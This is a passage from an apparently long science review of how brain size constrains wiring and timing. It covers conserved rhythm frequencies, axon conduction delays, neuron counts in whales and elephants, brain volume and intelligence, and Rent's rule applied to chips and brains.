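The table combines the frequencies that Buzsáki and colleagues give for particular animals with the standard ranges for the other rhythms.

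| Rhythm | Where it arises | Frequency (Hz) | Change in larger brains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ripples | Hippocampus | 160–180 in mice, 130–160 in rats, 110 in humans | Falls by about a third |
| Gamma | Local cortical circuits | 30–80 | Little |
| Beta | Motor system, among others | 13–30 | Little |
| Sleep spindles | Thalamus and cortex | 10–15 | Little |
| Alpha | Thalamus and cortex | 8–13 | Little |
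| Theta | Hippocampus | 6–10 in rodents, 4–6 in carnivores, 1–4 in humans | Falls by about two-thirds |

The hippocampus is a brain region important for memory, and the thalamus, near the brain's centre, exchanges signals with most of the cortex.

Karbowski's volume figures imply that a human brain is about 8.5 times as wide as a rat's. If frequency fell in proportion to width, a 10 Hz rhythm in the rat would run at 1.2 Hz in humans. The frequencies of alpha waves and sleep spindles do not drop nearly that much. Ripples slow 1.3-fold from rat to human and theta slows 3.2-fold, based on the midpoints of their frequency ranges.

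Theta is therefore a large exception, and it complicates the claim that the relationships between rhythms stay the same. A 40 Hz gamma rhythm completes five cycles during one cycle of 8 Hz theta, but 16 during one cycle of human theta at 2.5 Hz.

Brain size doesn't fully explain why theta is slower in some mammals than in others. *A learning-evoked slow-oscillatory architecture paces population activity for offline reactivation*, a paper on a rhythm of about 2 Hz in the human temporal lobe, puts theta at roughly 5 to 12 Hz in mice and rats and 3 to 7 Hz in bats, rabbits, cats and primates. Many bats have smaller brains than a rat, so their slow theta must have some other cause.

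The evidence is also thinner for very large brains. Buzsáki and colleagues show example traces from bats, rats, rabbits, cats, dogs, macaques and humans, but none from an animal with a larger brain than ours.

### How far a signal travels in half a cycle

If neurons respond readily for half of each cycle, a signal sent at the start of that stretch has half a cycle to reach its target. The greatest distance it can cover is

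distance = speed / (2 × frequency).

Half a cycle at 40 Hz lasts 12.5 milliseconds. In that time, a signal travels 12.5 cm at 10 m/s and 1.25 cm at 1 m/s. The next table gives the distances for other rhythms and speeds. The speeds include 3.4 m/s, Ruthig and colleagues' median for human callosal axons, and 50 m/s, which Wen and Chklovskii's rule gives for a myelinated axon 10 micrometres thick.

| Rhythm | Half a cycle | At 1 m/s | At 3.4 m/s | At 10 m/s | At 50 m/s |
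|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ripples, 110 Hz | 4.5 ms | 0.5 cm | 1.5 cm | 4.5 cm | 23 cm |
| Gamma, 40 Hz | 12.5 ms | 1.25 cm | 4.3 cm | 12.5 cm | 63 cm |
| Alpha, 10 Hz | 50 ms | 5 cm | 17 cm | 50 cm | 2.5 m |
| Slow oscillation, 1 Hz | 500 ms | 50 cm | 1.7 m | 5 m | 25 m |

On a 12 cm route between the temporal lobes, median axons are fast enough for alpha rhythms but much too slow for gamma. The window restricts fast rhythms that rely on ordinary axons, but it doesn't set a maximum brain size. Buzsáki and colleagues note that fast rhythms usually synchronize cells only within a small volume, while slow ones can involve networks across the whole brain.

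Even perfectly straight axons conducting at 3.4 m/s could reach only about 320 cubic centimetres of tissue within half a gamma cycle, less than a quarter of a human brain. As a brain grows, this volume stays the same but becomes a smaller share of the whole, similar to the fall in connection density. The smaller share matters only if a task requires the whole brain to keep time at 40 Hz.

A signal delayed by more than half a cycle can still be effective if it arrives a full cycle late, in the next responsive stretch, provided the rhythm lasts that long. Karvat, Crespo-García and colleagues (2026), in *Universal rhythmic architecture uncovers two modes of neural dynamics*, measured how well the phase of a brain signal, meaning its position in the cycle, predicts its phase one and a half cycles later. They found that some frequency bands, including alpha, contain sustained rhythms, while others,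 including low gamma, consist mostly of short bursts. In 37 people, activity kept a consistent phase for an average of 5.3 cycles in the sustained bands and 3.6 in the bursty ones. At 40 Hz, 3.6 cycles last 90 milliseconds, so a signal one cycle late would still arrive during the burst, but one four cycles late would arrive after it ended.

### A small minority of thick axons

Buzsáki and colleagues propose that large brains preserve their timing by adding a few very thick axons, which carry signals faster. Thickening every axon would take up far too much space, but a small number of thick ones might be enough to keep distant regions synchronized.

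Their main anatomical evidence comes from *Functional Trade-Offs in White Matter Axonal Scaling* (Wang, Shultz and colleagues, 2008), which compared white matter in mammals from shrews to whales and used axon diameters to estimate how long signals take to cross the brain. Crossing times for the widest axons stay between about 1 and 5 milliseconds across species, while the average for all myelinated axons rises steeply with brain size. The comparison of the widest axons is somewhat rough, because Wang and colleagues used the ten widest in every 10,000 square micrometres of tissue for most species but the single widest they saw for the shrew, mouse and rat.

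In humans, the thickest 0.1% of callosal axons can exceed 10 micrometres in diameter. An axon of that diameter has about 170 times the cross-sectional area of the median one, so if one in a thousand is this thick, the callosum needs about 17% more space.

The drawback of the thickest axons is their limited capacity. Buzsáki and colleagues estimate that 2 to 3% of cortical neurons have callosal axons. With 16 billion cortical neurons, that makes 320 to 480 million axons, of which only 320,000 to 480,000 would be in the thickest 0.1%. These might carry a timing signal between the hemispheres, but, as Ringo and his co-authors argued, detailed information would still have to travel along the slow axons.

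Electrical recordings can make this fast minority seem more typical than it is. *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter* notes that such recordings often favour fast-conducting axons for technical reasons. Even axons that connect the same two distant areas can differ considerably in speed.

Buzsáki and colleagues also leave open which neurons most of the thickest axons belong to. Some belong to inhibitory neurons with long-range connections, whose axons can be 3 micrometres thick in rats. Models suggest that these neurons are important for synchronizing gamma rhythms across the brain, which would fit the proposal well.

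They illustrate the need for fast conduction with the distance between the hemispheres, which is about 5 to 10 mm in mice and 70 to 140 mm in humans. (The author manuscript prints both ranges in micrometres, which must be an error for millimetres.) At 5 m/s, which they consider sufficient for mice, a signal crosses in 1 to 2 milliseconds. In humans it would take 14 to 28 milliseconds, more than half a gamma cycle. Matching the mouse's crossing time would require about 70 m/s, and so axons around 14 micrometres thick. Crossing within half a gamma cycle requires only 5.6 to 11 m/s, which axons 1.1 to 2.2 micrometres thick can provide. The number of thick axons a large brain needs therefore depends heavily on how exact the timing has to be.

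Slow waves in sleep are less convincing evidence of compensation. Buzsáki and colleagues report that these waves travel at 0.02 to 0.1 m/s in rats and 1.2 to 7 m/s in humans, and suggest that the higher speed lets matching brain regions keep similar timing in both species. But the speed rises 60- to 70-fold, while the brain is only 8.5 times as wide. A wave would take about 20 to 125 milliseconds to travel 15 cm in a human brain, and 180 to 880 milliseconds to travel a proportional 1.8 cm in a rat brain. The human wave arrives much sooner, so on these figures the timing isn't preserved. The rat's waves are also far slower than the 1 m/s of a thin bare axon. They probably spread step by step through local circuits, so their speed is weak evidence about thick axons.

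### Synchrony in spite of delay

Two regions can fire at the same moment even when the axons between them are slow. But according to *When long-range zero-lag synchronization is feasible in cortical networks*, several theoretical studies concluded that direct excitation with delays does not easily synchronize two oscillators exactly.

Vicente, Gollo and colleagues (2008), in *Dynamical relaying can yield zero time lag neuronal synchrony*, simulated a solution that adds a third group of neurons between the other two. Each outer group exchanges signals with the middle one, the relay, but not with the other outer group. When an outer neuron fires, it shifts the timing of the relay, which then sends the same signal back to both sides at once. This signal shifts the timing of each outer neuron, and the size and direction of the shift depend on where that neuron is in its cycle. Over a few exchanges,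 these shifts remove the timing difference between the outer neurons, so they fire together.

In the simplest version, each of three model neurons fired every 14.7 milliseconds if left alone, and each signal took 8 milliseconds to reach the next neuron. The outer two started at random points in their cycles and soon synchronized. Vicente and colleagues then tried 30 delays, from 1 to 30 milliseconds, and the outer neurons synchronized at all except 3 and 10 milliseconds, where all three neurons fired chaotically. Two directly connected neurons failed to synchronize over large parts of the same range.

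The method also worked with three populations of 4,175 neurons each. Each population had its own rhythm, with a period of about 34 milliseconds, and each neuron received input from only 0.25% of the excitatory neurons in a neighbouring population. With a delay of 12 milliseconds on each link, the two outer populations fired together. When Vicente and colleagues removed the relay and connected the outer populations directly, they no longer fired together.

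Signals must take the same time to travel between the relay and each side. If they take 8 milliseconds on one side and 11 on the other, the outer neurons fire about 3 milliseconds apart, or less if the axons on each side vary widely in speed. The thalamus may suit this role, because Vicente and colleagues cite evidence that its signals take about the same time to reach almost any part of the cortex. However, each half of the thalamus connects almost entirely to its own hemisphere, so synchrony between the hemispheres depends mainly on the corpus callosum.

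Brain size matters little to this mechanism as long as the groups already have similar rhythms and the delays on the two sides match. In simulations where the groups had no strong rhythm of their own, the connections created one, and its period depended strongly on the delay. A larger brain that relied on such a rhythm would slow down.

Synchrony also does not make signals travel faster. The outer groups can fire together despite the delay between them because each cycle resembles the last. If something unexpected happens in one group, the other can't respond until a signal has passed through the relay, which takes at least 24 milliseconds when each link takes 12. Relays can therefore preserve a rhythm in a large brain, but delays still slow computations that need new information at every step.

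### Conserved cells or conserved timing?

The frequencies may have stayed the same for a simpler reason. Neurons in different mammals have similar membranes and ion channels, the pores through which electrical charge enters and leaves a cell, so small circuits of them may oscillate at similar rates in any brain. In that case, the frequency did not depend on distance, and nothing had to compensate for it.

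Buzsáki and colleagues reply that brains can change their timing when they need to. The circuits that control breathing run at rates from 0.5 breaths a minute in large aquatic mammals to 100 in mice, a 200-fold range. *The brain timewise* adds that heart rate also falls with body size, in strong contrast to brain rhythms. But breathing has to follow the body's need for oxygen, and it is generated by different circuits from cortical rhythms, so its flexibility is only indirect evidence about the cortex.

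Mouse genetics provides a better test. Buzsáki and colleagues cite a study in which a single gene could explain more than 80% of the variation in theta frequency between strains during REM sleep. Evolution could apparently have changed this frequency quite easily. But the simpler explanation assumes that molecular differences can set a rhythm's pace without any change in brain size, and the finding implies that they can.

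The pattern of constancy fits that explanation fairly well. Gamma comes from local circuits, which need not spread out much as a brain grows, and its frequency hardly changes. Buzsáki and colleagues themselves accept that conserved channels, cells and synapses in the thalamus could account for the frequency of sleep spindles. Theta, which slows the most, depends on neurons with long axons that reach across much of the hippocampus. In rats, it travels along the hippocampus as a wave that falls half a cycle behind from one end to the other. Half a cycle lasts about 62 milliseconds at 8 Hz and 200 at 2.5 Hz, so a slower wave with the same lag could cross a hippocampus 3.2 times as long at the same speed. Buzsáki and colleagues speculate that growing delays helped to slow theta.

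Recordings from lizards support a role for cell chemistry in at least one rhythm. Bergel, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Sleep-dependent infraslow rhythms are evolutionarily conserved across reptiles and mammals*, studied a very slow rise and fall in brain activity during sleep. One cycle lasted 51 seconds in humans, 47 in rats and 49 in pigeons, but an average of 113 in seven lizard species. Body temperature accounted for 88% of the variation between species. The correlation is less informative than that figure suggests, because the animals fall into two groups, cool lizards and warm mammals and birds, which differ in many other ways. Still, human and rat cycles are almost equally long, and conduction delays of a few tens of milliseconds could hardly affect a 50-second cycle, so a rhythm can evidently keep its pace across brain sizes without faster axons.

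Karvat and colleagues' study supports the idea that higher-frequency brain rhythms keep their timing across mammals. They analysed 12 datasets from 848 people and 11 rats and found the same alternation of sustained and bursty frequency bands in every dataset. However, they labelled a dominant peak anywhere from 6 to 14 Hz as alpha, so two animals can share the pattern even if one's alpha rhythm is twice as fast as the other's. They also studied only two species.

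Brain rhythms with similar frequencies in different species may not come from similar circuits. Live Science's *'Universal' brain wave pattern discovered across primate species* describes recordings in which gamma rhythms were strongest in the upper layers of the primate cortex, and alpha and beta rhythms in the deeper layers. This pattern did not appear in mice. By contrast, *The brain and its time* cites work on monkeys, cats, rats and mice in which single neurons fired more alike in the same region of different species than in different regions of one species. This suggests that regional circuits preserve some of their timing on their own.

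Conserved cells can explain why two distant areas oscillate at the same frequency, but the areas need connections to oscillate in synchrony. Slow oscillations in the two hemispheres are largely independent in mice born without a corpus callosum, and they become largely independent in cats after surgeons cut it. The case that thick axons compensate for brain size therefore depends on synchrony between distant areas. Neither Karvat and colleagues' frequency bands nor Bergel and colleagues' cycle lengths measure how precise that synchrony is in brains of different sizes.

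## Whales, elephants, primates and people as tests

Several living animals have brains larger than the sizes at which performance peaks in the models. In Hofman's model, the peak for primates is at about 3,500 cubic centimetres, or about 3.6 kg. An African elephant's brain weighs about 4.6 kg and a killer whale's about 6 kg, while published figures for the sperm whale range from almost 8 kg to about 10 kg. Whether these animals are a fair test depends partly on how many neurons their brains contain, and published estimates of that number differ more than tenfold for some whales.

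### Counting neurons in the largest brains

The conflicting estimates come from two counting methods. In stereology, researchers cut the brain into slices, count the cells inside small frames at sampled positions, and scale up to the whole volume. With the isotropic fractionator, which Herculano-Houzel helped to develop, researchers turn the tissue into a uniform suspension of cell nuclei, stain the neurons' nuclei, and count them in a few drops.

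*The elephant brain in numbers* (2014) used the fractionator to count 257 billion neurons in one African elephant's brain, three times the human total. But 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum. The cerebral cortex had only 5.6 billion, about a third as many as the human cortex, despite having more than twice its mass.

Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, used the same method on half of a minke whale's brain and doubled the result to estimate 3.2 billion cortical neurons. A stereological study from 2007 had estimated 12.8 billion. The gap is wider still for the long-finned pilot whale. Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, used stereology on ten animals and reported an average of 37.2 billion, more than in any mammal counted before.

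Ridgway, Brownson and colleagues (2019) claim in *Higher neuron densities in the cerebral cortex and larger cerebellums may limit dive times* that the killer whale has the most cortical neurons on record. The neuron density and amount of gray matter they report imply about 43 billion.

The table compares the estimates. The predicted numbers come from a formula relating the number of cortical neurons to brain mass, which Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues use for whales and even-toed hoofed mammals.

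| Animal | Brain mass (g) | Approximate volume (cm³) | Cortical neurons, fractionator (billions) | Cortical neurons, stereology (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sperm whale | 8,000 | 7,700 | 5.6 (predicted) | |
| Killer whale | 6,215 | 6,000 | 4.8 (predicted) | 43 |
| African elephant | 4,619 | 4,400 | 5.6 | |
| Long-finned pilot whale | 3,608 | 3,500 | 3.5 (predicted) | 37 |
| Minke whale | 2,684 | 2,600 | 3.2 | 12.8 |
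| Human | 1,460 | 1,400 | 16 | 21 |

Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues blame the high counts on sparse sampling. The earlier minke study used 12 or 13 of more than 3,000 slices and counted at most 215 neurons per brain. Mortensen and colleagues counted an average of 198 per animal.

But small samples alone can't explain the gap. If neurons are scattered at random, a count of 200 has an error of about 7%, which is as likely to lower the estimate as to raise it. The estimates for all ten pilot whales fell between 29 and 46 billion neurons. A more than tenfold gap requires a systematic error, such as frames that landed mostly in dense tissue or a stain that missed many whale neurons. Mortensen and colleagues spaced their samples evenly across the neocortex, which should have kept the frames from landing mostly in dense tissue.

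Ridgway and colleagues based their killer whale figure on neuron density measured in only four places. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues object that the estimate gives every layer of the cortex equal weight, although the thick outermost layer has about 500 neurons per cubic millimetre and the layer beneath it has about 37,000. But even if the outermost layer filled a third of the cortex and the dense layer took up almost no space, the total would still be about 27 billion neurons.

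The low counts have somewhat better support because they were predicted in advance. *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla* (2014) proposed that whales would follow the same rule as even-toed hoofed mammals such as giraffes and antelopes. The broader rule for non-primates gave 3.4 billion neurons for a cortex the size of the minke whale's, close to the 3.2 billion found. The two methods also broadly agree on the minke's other brain cells. Ridgway and colleagues cite work in which the methods agreed on neurons too, when the stereological samples were large enough.

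Still, the new count comes from one animal, and from a research group that had predicted the result. The group preserved the other half of the brain, so a careful stereological count of the same brain may be possible.

### What a large brain with few neurons can test

If the low neuron counts are right, whale and elephant brains don't test a limit for primates. A primate cortex as large as the minke's should contain about 36 billion neurons, eleven times the number found in the minke. Hofman's limit concerns the wiring that such a densely packed cortex would need. Under Wen and Chklovskii's square-root rule, the minimum delay would be about 40% shorter for an elephant's 5.6 billion cortical neurons than for a human's 16 billion.

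Signals still have to cross the whole brain, however few neurons it contains. If brains had the same shape, an elephant's would be about 1.5 times as wide as a human's and a sperm whale's about 1.8 times. With axons of equal thickness, signal delays would increase by the same factors. These animals therefore show that brains this large, with longer internal distances than ours, can develop, get enough blood and keep working for decades.

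Elephant and whale brains also show that the cortex need not crowd out other structures. In the elephant, about 1,770 g of the brain lies outside the cortex. The curves reconstructed from Hofman's figures would leave only about 410 cubic centimetres outside the cortex in a primate brain as large as the elephant's. White matter makes up 34% of the minke's brain, about the same as Hofman's figure for humans, although the same curves predict 47% for a primate brain of the minke's size. In Ridgway and colleagues' dolphins, cortical gray matter fills 41% of a 783 g brain and 44% of the killer whale's larger brain, so its share doesn't fall with size. If there is a peak where the cortex squeezes out other structures, it is specific to the primate layout rather than common to all large brains.

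The high whale counts would be a much harder test of these arguments. If they are right, a killer whale has 43 billion cortical neurons, 2.7 times as many as a human, in a brain more than four times as large. That would show that evolution can build a working brain that connects far more cortical neurons than ours does. But it wouldn't show how much the additional neurons contribute, because whale cortex differs from primate cortex in other ways. For example, it lacks a well-developed fourth layer, the layer that receives most of the input from the senses in primates.

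The existence of a large brain also doesn't prove that its size improves thinking. One explanation for whale brains is that complex social life favoured greater mental ability. Another is that they evolved partly to produce heat, because water draws heat from the body far faster than air does. In that case, a whale could benefit from a larger brain even if the extra tissue added little computing capacity. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues note that all the minke's cortical neurons contain a protein associated with heat production, compared with about 35% in even-toed hoofed mammals. They also cite evidence that the minke's neurons have shorter dendrites and fewer sites for synapses than a giraffe's.

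A brain can also be too large for an animal's way of life before it reaches the size at which its capacity peaks. Ridgway and colleagues compared a killer whale with a Cuvier's beaked whale of similar body size. The beaked whale's brain weighed 2,004 g, a third as much as the killer whale's. Beaked whales can stay underwater for more than two hours, while killer whales surface after about ten minutes, and Ridgway and colleagues suggest that a smaller brain saves oxygen. They studied few species, and differences in muscle and blood also affect diving, so the comparison is only suggestive. Even if they are right, the comparison would show that a large brain uses a lot of oxygen, not that it computes less well.

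### Brain size and performance among primates

Comparisons between orders of mammals are difficult for the same reason as the whale comparisons, which is that brain mass is a poor guide to the number of cortical neurons. A giraffe's brain weighs about 700 g and has 1.7 billion cortical neurons, while a chimpanzee's weighs about 450 g and has 6 to 7 billion. A minke whale has roughly as many cortical neurons as a baboon, in a brain 18 times as heavy. A chapter in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013) notes that cows and chimpanzees have brains of similar mass but very different abilities. If the number of cortical neurons matters more than brain mass, a failure of huge brains to outperform ours would not be evidence of diminishing returns.

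Primates are a better test because their neuron numbers rise almost in proportion to brain size. In *Overall brain size, and not encephalization quotient, best predicts cognitive ability across non-human primates*, Deaner, Isler and colleagues (2007) combined results from many published experiments into one score for each genus. Absolute brain size predicted the scores better than the encephalization quotient, which compares an animal's brain with the size expected for its body. For example, according to *In the Light of Evolution*, gorillas outperform capuchin monkeys, which have very large brains for their bodies but smaller brains than gorillas in absolute terms.

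MacLean, Hare and colleagues later tested animals directly instead of combining old experiments. For *The evolution of self-control* (2014), they gave two problem-solving tasks to 567 animals from 36 species, including many primates. In one task, an animal had to reach food in a transparent cylinder by going round to an open end rather than grabbing at it through the wall. Absolute brain volume again predicted performance best.

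Both results count against a peak within the range of living non-human primates, since larger-brained species generally did better. They are much weaker evidence about diminishing returns, because the shape of the curve depends on how researchers score performance. Suppose three species with brains of 100, 200 and 400 g solve 50, 75 and 87% of a set of puzzles. The gains shrink, partly because no species can score above 100%. On a harder set, the same species might solve 5, 15 and 40%, and the gains would grow.

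A peak doesn't depend on scoring in this way, because larger-brained species that performed worse would rank lower on any scale that kept the animals in the same order. Rankings across species can therefore be used to detect negative returns. Detecting diminishing returns requires a scale on which equal steps mean equal amounts of ability, which neither study provides.

There are also few primate species with large brains. Orangutans, chimpanzees and gorillas have brains of about 420 to 570 g. Humans have the largest, at about 1,460 g, and no living primate falls in between. Humans do far more than other apes, but they also have language, schooling and a long childhood, so comparing them with other apes can't isolate the effect of extra neurons.

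Factors other than brain size also influence these scores. Kabadayi and colleagues (2016) gave the cylinder task to ravens, which did about as well as great apes despite having tiny brains by comparison. Ravens' neurons are densely packed, but ravens still have fewer of them than great apes do. The result shows that a small brain with a suitable design can match a much larger one on some problems, though equal scores on one fairly easy task don't mean equal ability overall.

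Among primates, brain size also correlates with body size, lifespan and diet. So even if brain size predicts performance across species, that doesn't show that enlarging one species' brain, with everything else unchanged, would improve its scores by the predicted amount.

### Brain volume and test scores in people

Comparing people with one another removes many of these differences. In *Meta-analysis of associations between human brain volume and intelligence differences*, Pietschnig, Penke and colleagues (2015) combined 148 samples totalling more than 8,000 people and found an average correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and intelligence test scores. They concluded that earlier work had overestimated the relationship, partly because strong results were more likely to be published, but that it was still positive.

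In *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?* (2019), Nave, Jung and colleagues analyzed brain scans of 13,608 British adults, registering their analysis in advance to avoid selective publication. After adjusting for age, sex, height, social background and ancestry, they found a correlation of 0.19 between brain volume and scores on a short reasoning test. On an intelligence scale with a standard deviation of 15 points, a person whose brain is one standard deviation larger than average would be expected to score about 3 points higher. Brain volume would account for less than 4% of the variation in scores between people.

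Part of that correlation could still come from upbringing, since a family's circumstances may affect both brain growth and test scores. Comparing siblings removes differences between families. Lee, McGue and colleagues (2019), in *The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence*, note that earlier sibling studies, each with fewer than 100 people, had found no relationship. In a sample of 1,022 people, they found that the sibling with the larger brain tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.18 after correction for measurement error. In another 2,698 people, the correlation for head circumference was 0.19. The similar correlations suggest that family background doesn't explain most of the relationship, although siblings also differ in their genes and early health.

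These correlations describe a straight-line trend and don't show whether it flattens at large volumes. A gentle bend would be very hard to detect within the human range. Suppose the standard deviation of brain volume is 10% of the average, and scores rise with the logarithm of volume, so that each added cubic centimetre contributes less than the one before. For a brain two standard deviations above average, the curve would be only about half a point below a straight line. Even with 13,608 people, a standard statistical test would detect that bend only about a third of the time, and detecting it reliably would take more than 40,000.

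A peak within the human range would be far easier to detect. If scores peaked at a brain volume two standard deviations above average, or about 1,700 cubic centimetres, the bend would be five times as strong and easy to see in a sample of that size. But a peak at 3,500 cubic centimetres, far beyond almost any human brain, would be practically undetectable.

Brain volume is also a weak proxy for neuron number in people. *The uniqueness of the human brain* reports that counts of cortical neurons varied by 100% or more between individuals within each of three studies, far more than brain volume usually does. Some of that variation may be counting error. In the ten pilot whales that Mortensen and colleagues studied, heavier brains did not have significantly more neurons, though a sample that small could show only a strong relationship. If the same is true of people, the correlation between brain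 volume and test scores may partly reflect larger cells, more synapses or better insulated axons instead of more neurons. The small size of the correlation would then be little evidence of how much an added neuron contributes.

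## Rent's rule in brains and computer chips

Wiring requirements are easier to study in computer chips than in brains because engineers know where every wire runs. They have long used an empirical law called Rent's rule to predict how much wiring a larger circuit needs, and neuroscientists have since applied it to brains.

### What the rule describes

Draw a boundary around a block of B elements in a circuit. In a chip, an element is usually a logic gate, a few transistors that together compute a simple function such as AND. The number of wires that cross the boundary is roughly

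T = t × B^p,

where t is the average number of wires per element and p, the Rent exponent, lies between 0 and 1. With three wires per gate, a block of 10,000 gates has about 300 external wires if p is 0.5 and 3,000 if p is 0.75. A low exponent means that most wires stay local. At an exponent of 1, larger blocks have just as many external wires per gate as small ones.

E. F. Rent described the pattern in two internal IBM memoranda in 1960, according to *A method for validating Rent's rule for technological and biological networks* (Alcalde Cuesta, González Sequeiros and Lozano Rojo, 2017). *On a Pin Versus Block Relationship For Partitions of Logic Graphs* (Landman and Russo, 1971) made it widely known and reported exponents from 0.57 to 0.75. It also reported that the rule overestimates the number of external wires when a design is split into only a few large modules. *Communication Locality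 in Computation* (Greenfield, 2010) explains that a chip's pins are far larger than its internal wires, so far fewer wires can leave a chip than can run between its two halves.

To measure p, researchers usually have a program split the circuit into two roughly equal parts, cutting as few wires as it can, and then split each part again, and so on. At every level, the program counts the elements in each part and the wires that leave it. When the number of wires is plotted against the number of elements on logarithmic axes, the points fall close to a straight line whose slope is p. Finding the best possible cuts in a large circuit would take too long to compute, so programs look for good ones instead, and the measured exponent depends somewhat on the program.

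Greenfield puts the exponent at about 0.5 for static memory, whose cells form a regular grid, and up to 0.75 for irregular logic. Faster designs tend to need more connections. Russo (1972) found in *On the Tradeoff Between Logic Performance and Circuit-to-Pin Ratio for LSI* that the number of pins depends strongly on how fast the logic has to be. But an internally complex processor can still have few pins, and some small microprocessors come close to the theoretical minimum.

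### Why the exponent matters for size

A compact block of B elements in D dimensions is about B^(1/D) elements wide, and its surface grows as B^(1−1/D). If elements connect only to their neighbours, the number of external wires grows at the same rate, which gives a Rent exponent of 0.5 on a flat chip and 0.67 in a solid. A circuit with a higher exponent has more external wires than neighbour connections at its surface could supply, so some wires must be longer.

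How much longer follows from counting the wires at each scale. A block of B elements has about B^p external wires, or B^(p−1) per element. Those wires have to run roughly the width of the block, B^(1/D). Multiplying the two gives their contribution to the mean wire length, B^(p−1+1/D). If p exceeds 1 − 1/D, this contribution increases with block size, so the largest blocks dominate the total and

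mean wire length grows as N^(p−1+1/D),

where N is the number of elements in the whole circuit. If p is below 1 − 1/D, short wires dominate and the mean levels off. Exactly at the threshold, it grows only logarithmically. Donath derived the result for flat chips in 1979. According to Greenfield, his predicted lengths were off by a factor of about two, but measurements on many real designs later confirmed the general pattern.

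The table shows what happens to the mean wire length when a circuit gets 1,000 times as many elements at the same spacing.

| Rent exponent | Flat chip: mean wire grows by | Solid: mean wire grows by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | slightly (logarithmic) | levels off |
| 0.6 | 2.0 | levels off |
| 0.75 | 5.6 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 16 | 5.0 |
| 1 (random wiring) | 32 | 10 |

With a Rent exponent of 0.75, each doubling of the number of elements makes the average wire 19% longer on a flat chip and 6% longer in a three-dimensional circuit. Total wire length therefore rises somewhat faster than the number of elements, which is a mild form of diminishing returns. The longest wires grow faster than the average because they span the circuit's full width. When the number of elements increases 1,000-fold, these wires become about 32 times longer on the flat chip and 10 times longer in the three-dimensional circuit.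 The rule doesn't imply a best size, because it doesn't measure what the circuit can do.

Brains also have to make room for the longer axons. If axons keep the same thickness and fill a fixed share of the brain, and neurons are spaced x apart, each neuron needs a length of wire proportional to x × N^(p−2/3), which has to fit into a volume proportional to x³. Solving for x gives a brain volume, N × x³, that grows as N^(1.5p) when p is above 0.67. Random wiring (p = 1) gives N^1.5, the same power that Murre and Sturdy found for axons that run to a fixed number of scattered sites. At p = 0.75, a brain with 1,000 times the neurons needs about 2,400 times the volume.

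### A worm, a human brain and a chip

Bassett, Greenfield and colleagues compared the wiring of brains and a chip directly in *Efficient Physical Embedding of Topologically Complex Information Processing Networks* (2010). They used four networks:

- The chip was a standard test circuit of 440 logic gates.
- The nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* had 277 neurons, with a link wherever two neurons share a synapse.
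- One human network came from ordinary MRI scans of 259 people. It divided the brain into 104 regions and linked two regions if their gray matter volumes varied together from person to person.
- Another human network came from diffusion scans of five people, which trace fibres by the movement of water along them. It divided the brain into 1,000 regions.

Bassett and colleagues measured two exponents for each network. They got the partitioning exponent by repeatedly dividing the network, ignoring where its elements are. For the layout exponent, they placed 5,000 boxes of random size at random positions on the physical layout and counted the elements inside each box and the links that crossed its edge. In theory, when the partitioning exponent is above 1 − 1/D, the layout exponent can't be lower than it. A good layout brings the two exponents close together, while a random layout raises the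 layout exponent to 1.

They also rewired the networks without moving any elements. One version used nearly the shortest links possible, and another linked elements at random. The table gives mean link lengths as multiples of the typical spacing between elements.

| Network | Exponent, partitioning | Exponent, layout | Actual length | Shortest links | Random links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 0.73 ± 0.04 | 0.90 ± 0.01 | 7.8 | 1.2 | 10.9 |
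| Worm | 0.77 ± 0.06 | 0.74 ± 0.07 | 53 | 1.3 | 88 |
| Human, MRI | 0.75 ± 0.07 | 0.83 ± 0.01 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 12.0 |
| Human, diffusion | 0.78 ± 0.07 | 0.78 ± 0.01 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 10.9 |

All four partitioning exponents are above 0.67, so none of the networks is wired like a simple three-dimensional grid. In the human diffusion network, links are about twice as long as in the shortest version but less than half as long as random ones. The shortest wiring lowered the partitioning exponents to between 0.43 and 0.59. Bassett and colleagues conclude that brains and chips use extra wire to support more complex connections and lay out those connections efficiently.

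There is good evidence that the human diffusion network is laid out efficiently, because its two exponents match. The evidence is poor for the chip, whose layout exponent is far above the minimum. Chip designers probably aren't responsible for this, because the researchers placed the gates with their own optimisation program and note that earlier work achieved a better exponent.

A matching exponent also doesn't mean that a layout uses as little wire as possible. The exponent describes how wiring changes with block size, so a layout could have the ideal exponent and still use twice the wire it needs. Another test is to move the elements while keeping every connection. This has an advantage over rewiring, which would probably change what the network can do. *Networks*, an online set of notes that quotes a 2018 review by Stiso and Bassett, reports that rearranging the areas of the macaque cortex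 could reduce wiring by 32%, and rearranging the worm's neurons by 48%. The links that would shorten most tend to be those that keep path lengths low.

### From one brain to all mammals

Bassett and colleagues also used the human exponents to predict how white matter grows across species. They treat white matter as a ball whose cross-section grows as the two-thirds power of its volume, W. If each square millimetre of cross-section holds the same number of connections in every species, the number of connections is proportional to W^(2/3). They take the number of processing elements to be proportional to gray matter volume, G. Rent's rule then gives

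W^(2/3) ∝ G^p, so W ∝ G^(1.5p).

A layout exponent of 0.83 predicts that white matter grows as the 1.24 power of gray matter, and an exponent of 0.78 predicts a power of 1.17. Both powers are close to those measured across mammals, which are mostly between 1.2 and 1.3. The match is impressive because the predictions come from one species, with no parameter adjusted to fit the others.

Rent's rule is less useful for predicting very large brains. The two scanning methods give exponents that differ by 0.07, and an even smaller difference can move the peak in Hofman's model by many litres. The diffusion scans may also underestimate the exponent, because they tend to miss long fibres.

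The derivation assumes that all mammals share one exponent and that axons have the same cross-section in every brain, but average axon diameter rises slightly with brain size. Cell counts also cast doubt on a shared exponent. If brain volume grows as N^(1.5p), the power of about 1.5 in rodents would imply a p near 1, while the nearly proportional growth in primates would imply a p near 0.67. These estimates are unreliable because rodents' cells also get larger for reasons other than long-range wiring. But the human exponent can't explain both patterns unless the groups differ in some such way.

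Bassett and colleagues expect the exponent to vary between parts of the brain. Published volumes for the cerebellum imply a lower exponent than for the cortex, which would fit the cerebellum's mostly local wiring. The researchers couldn't check this because their scans didn't cover the cerebellum.

### How firm are the exponents?

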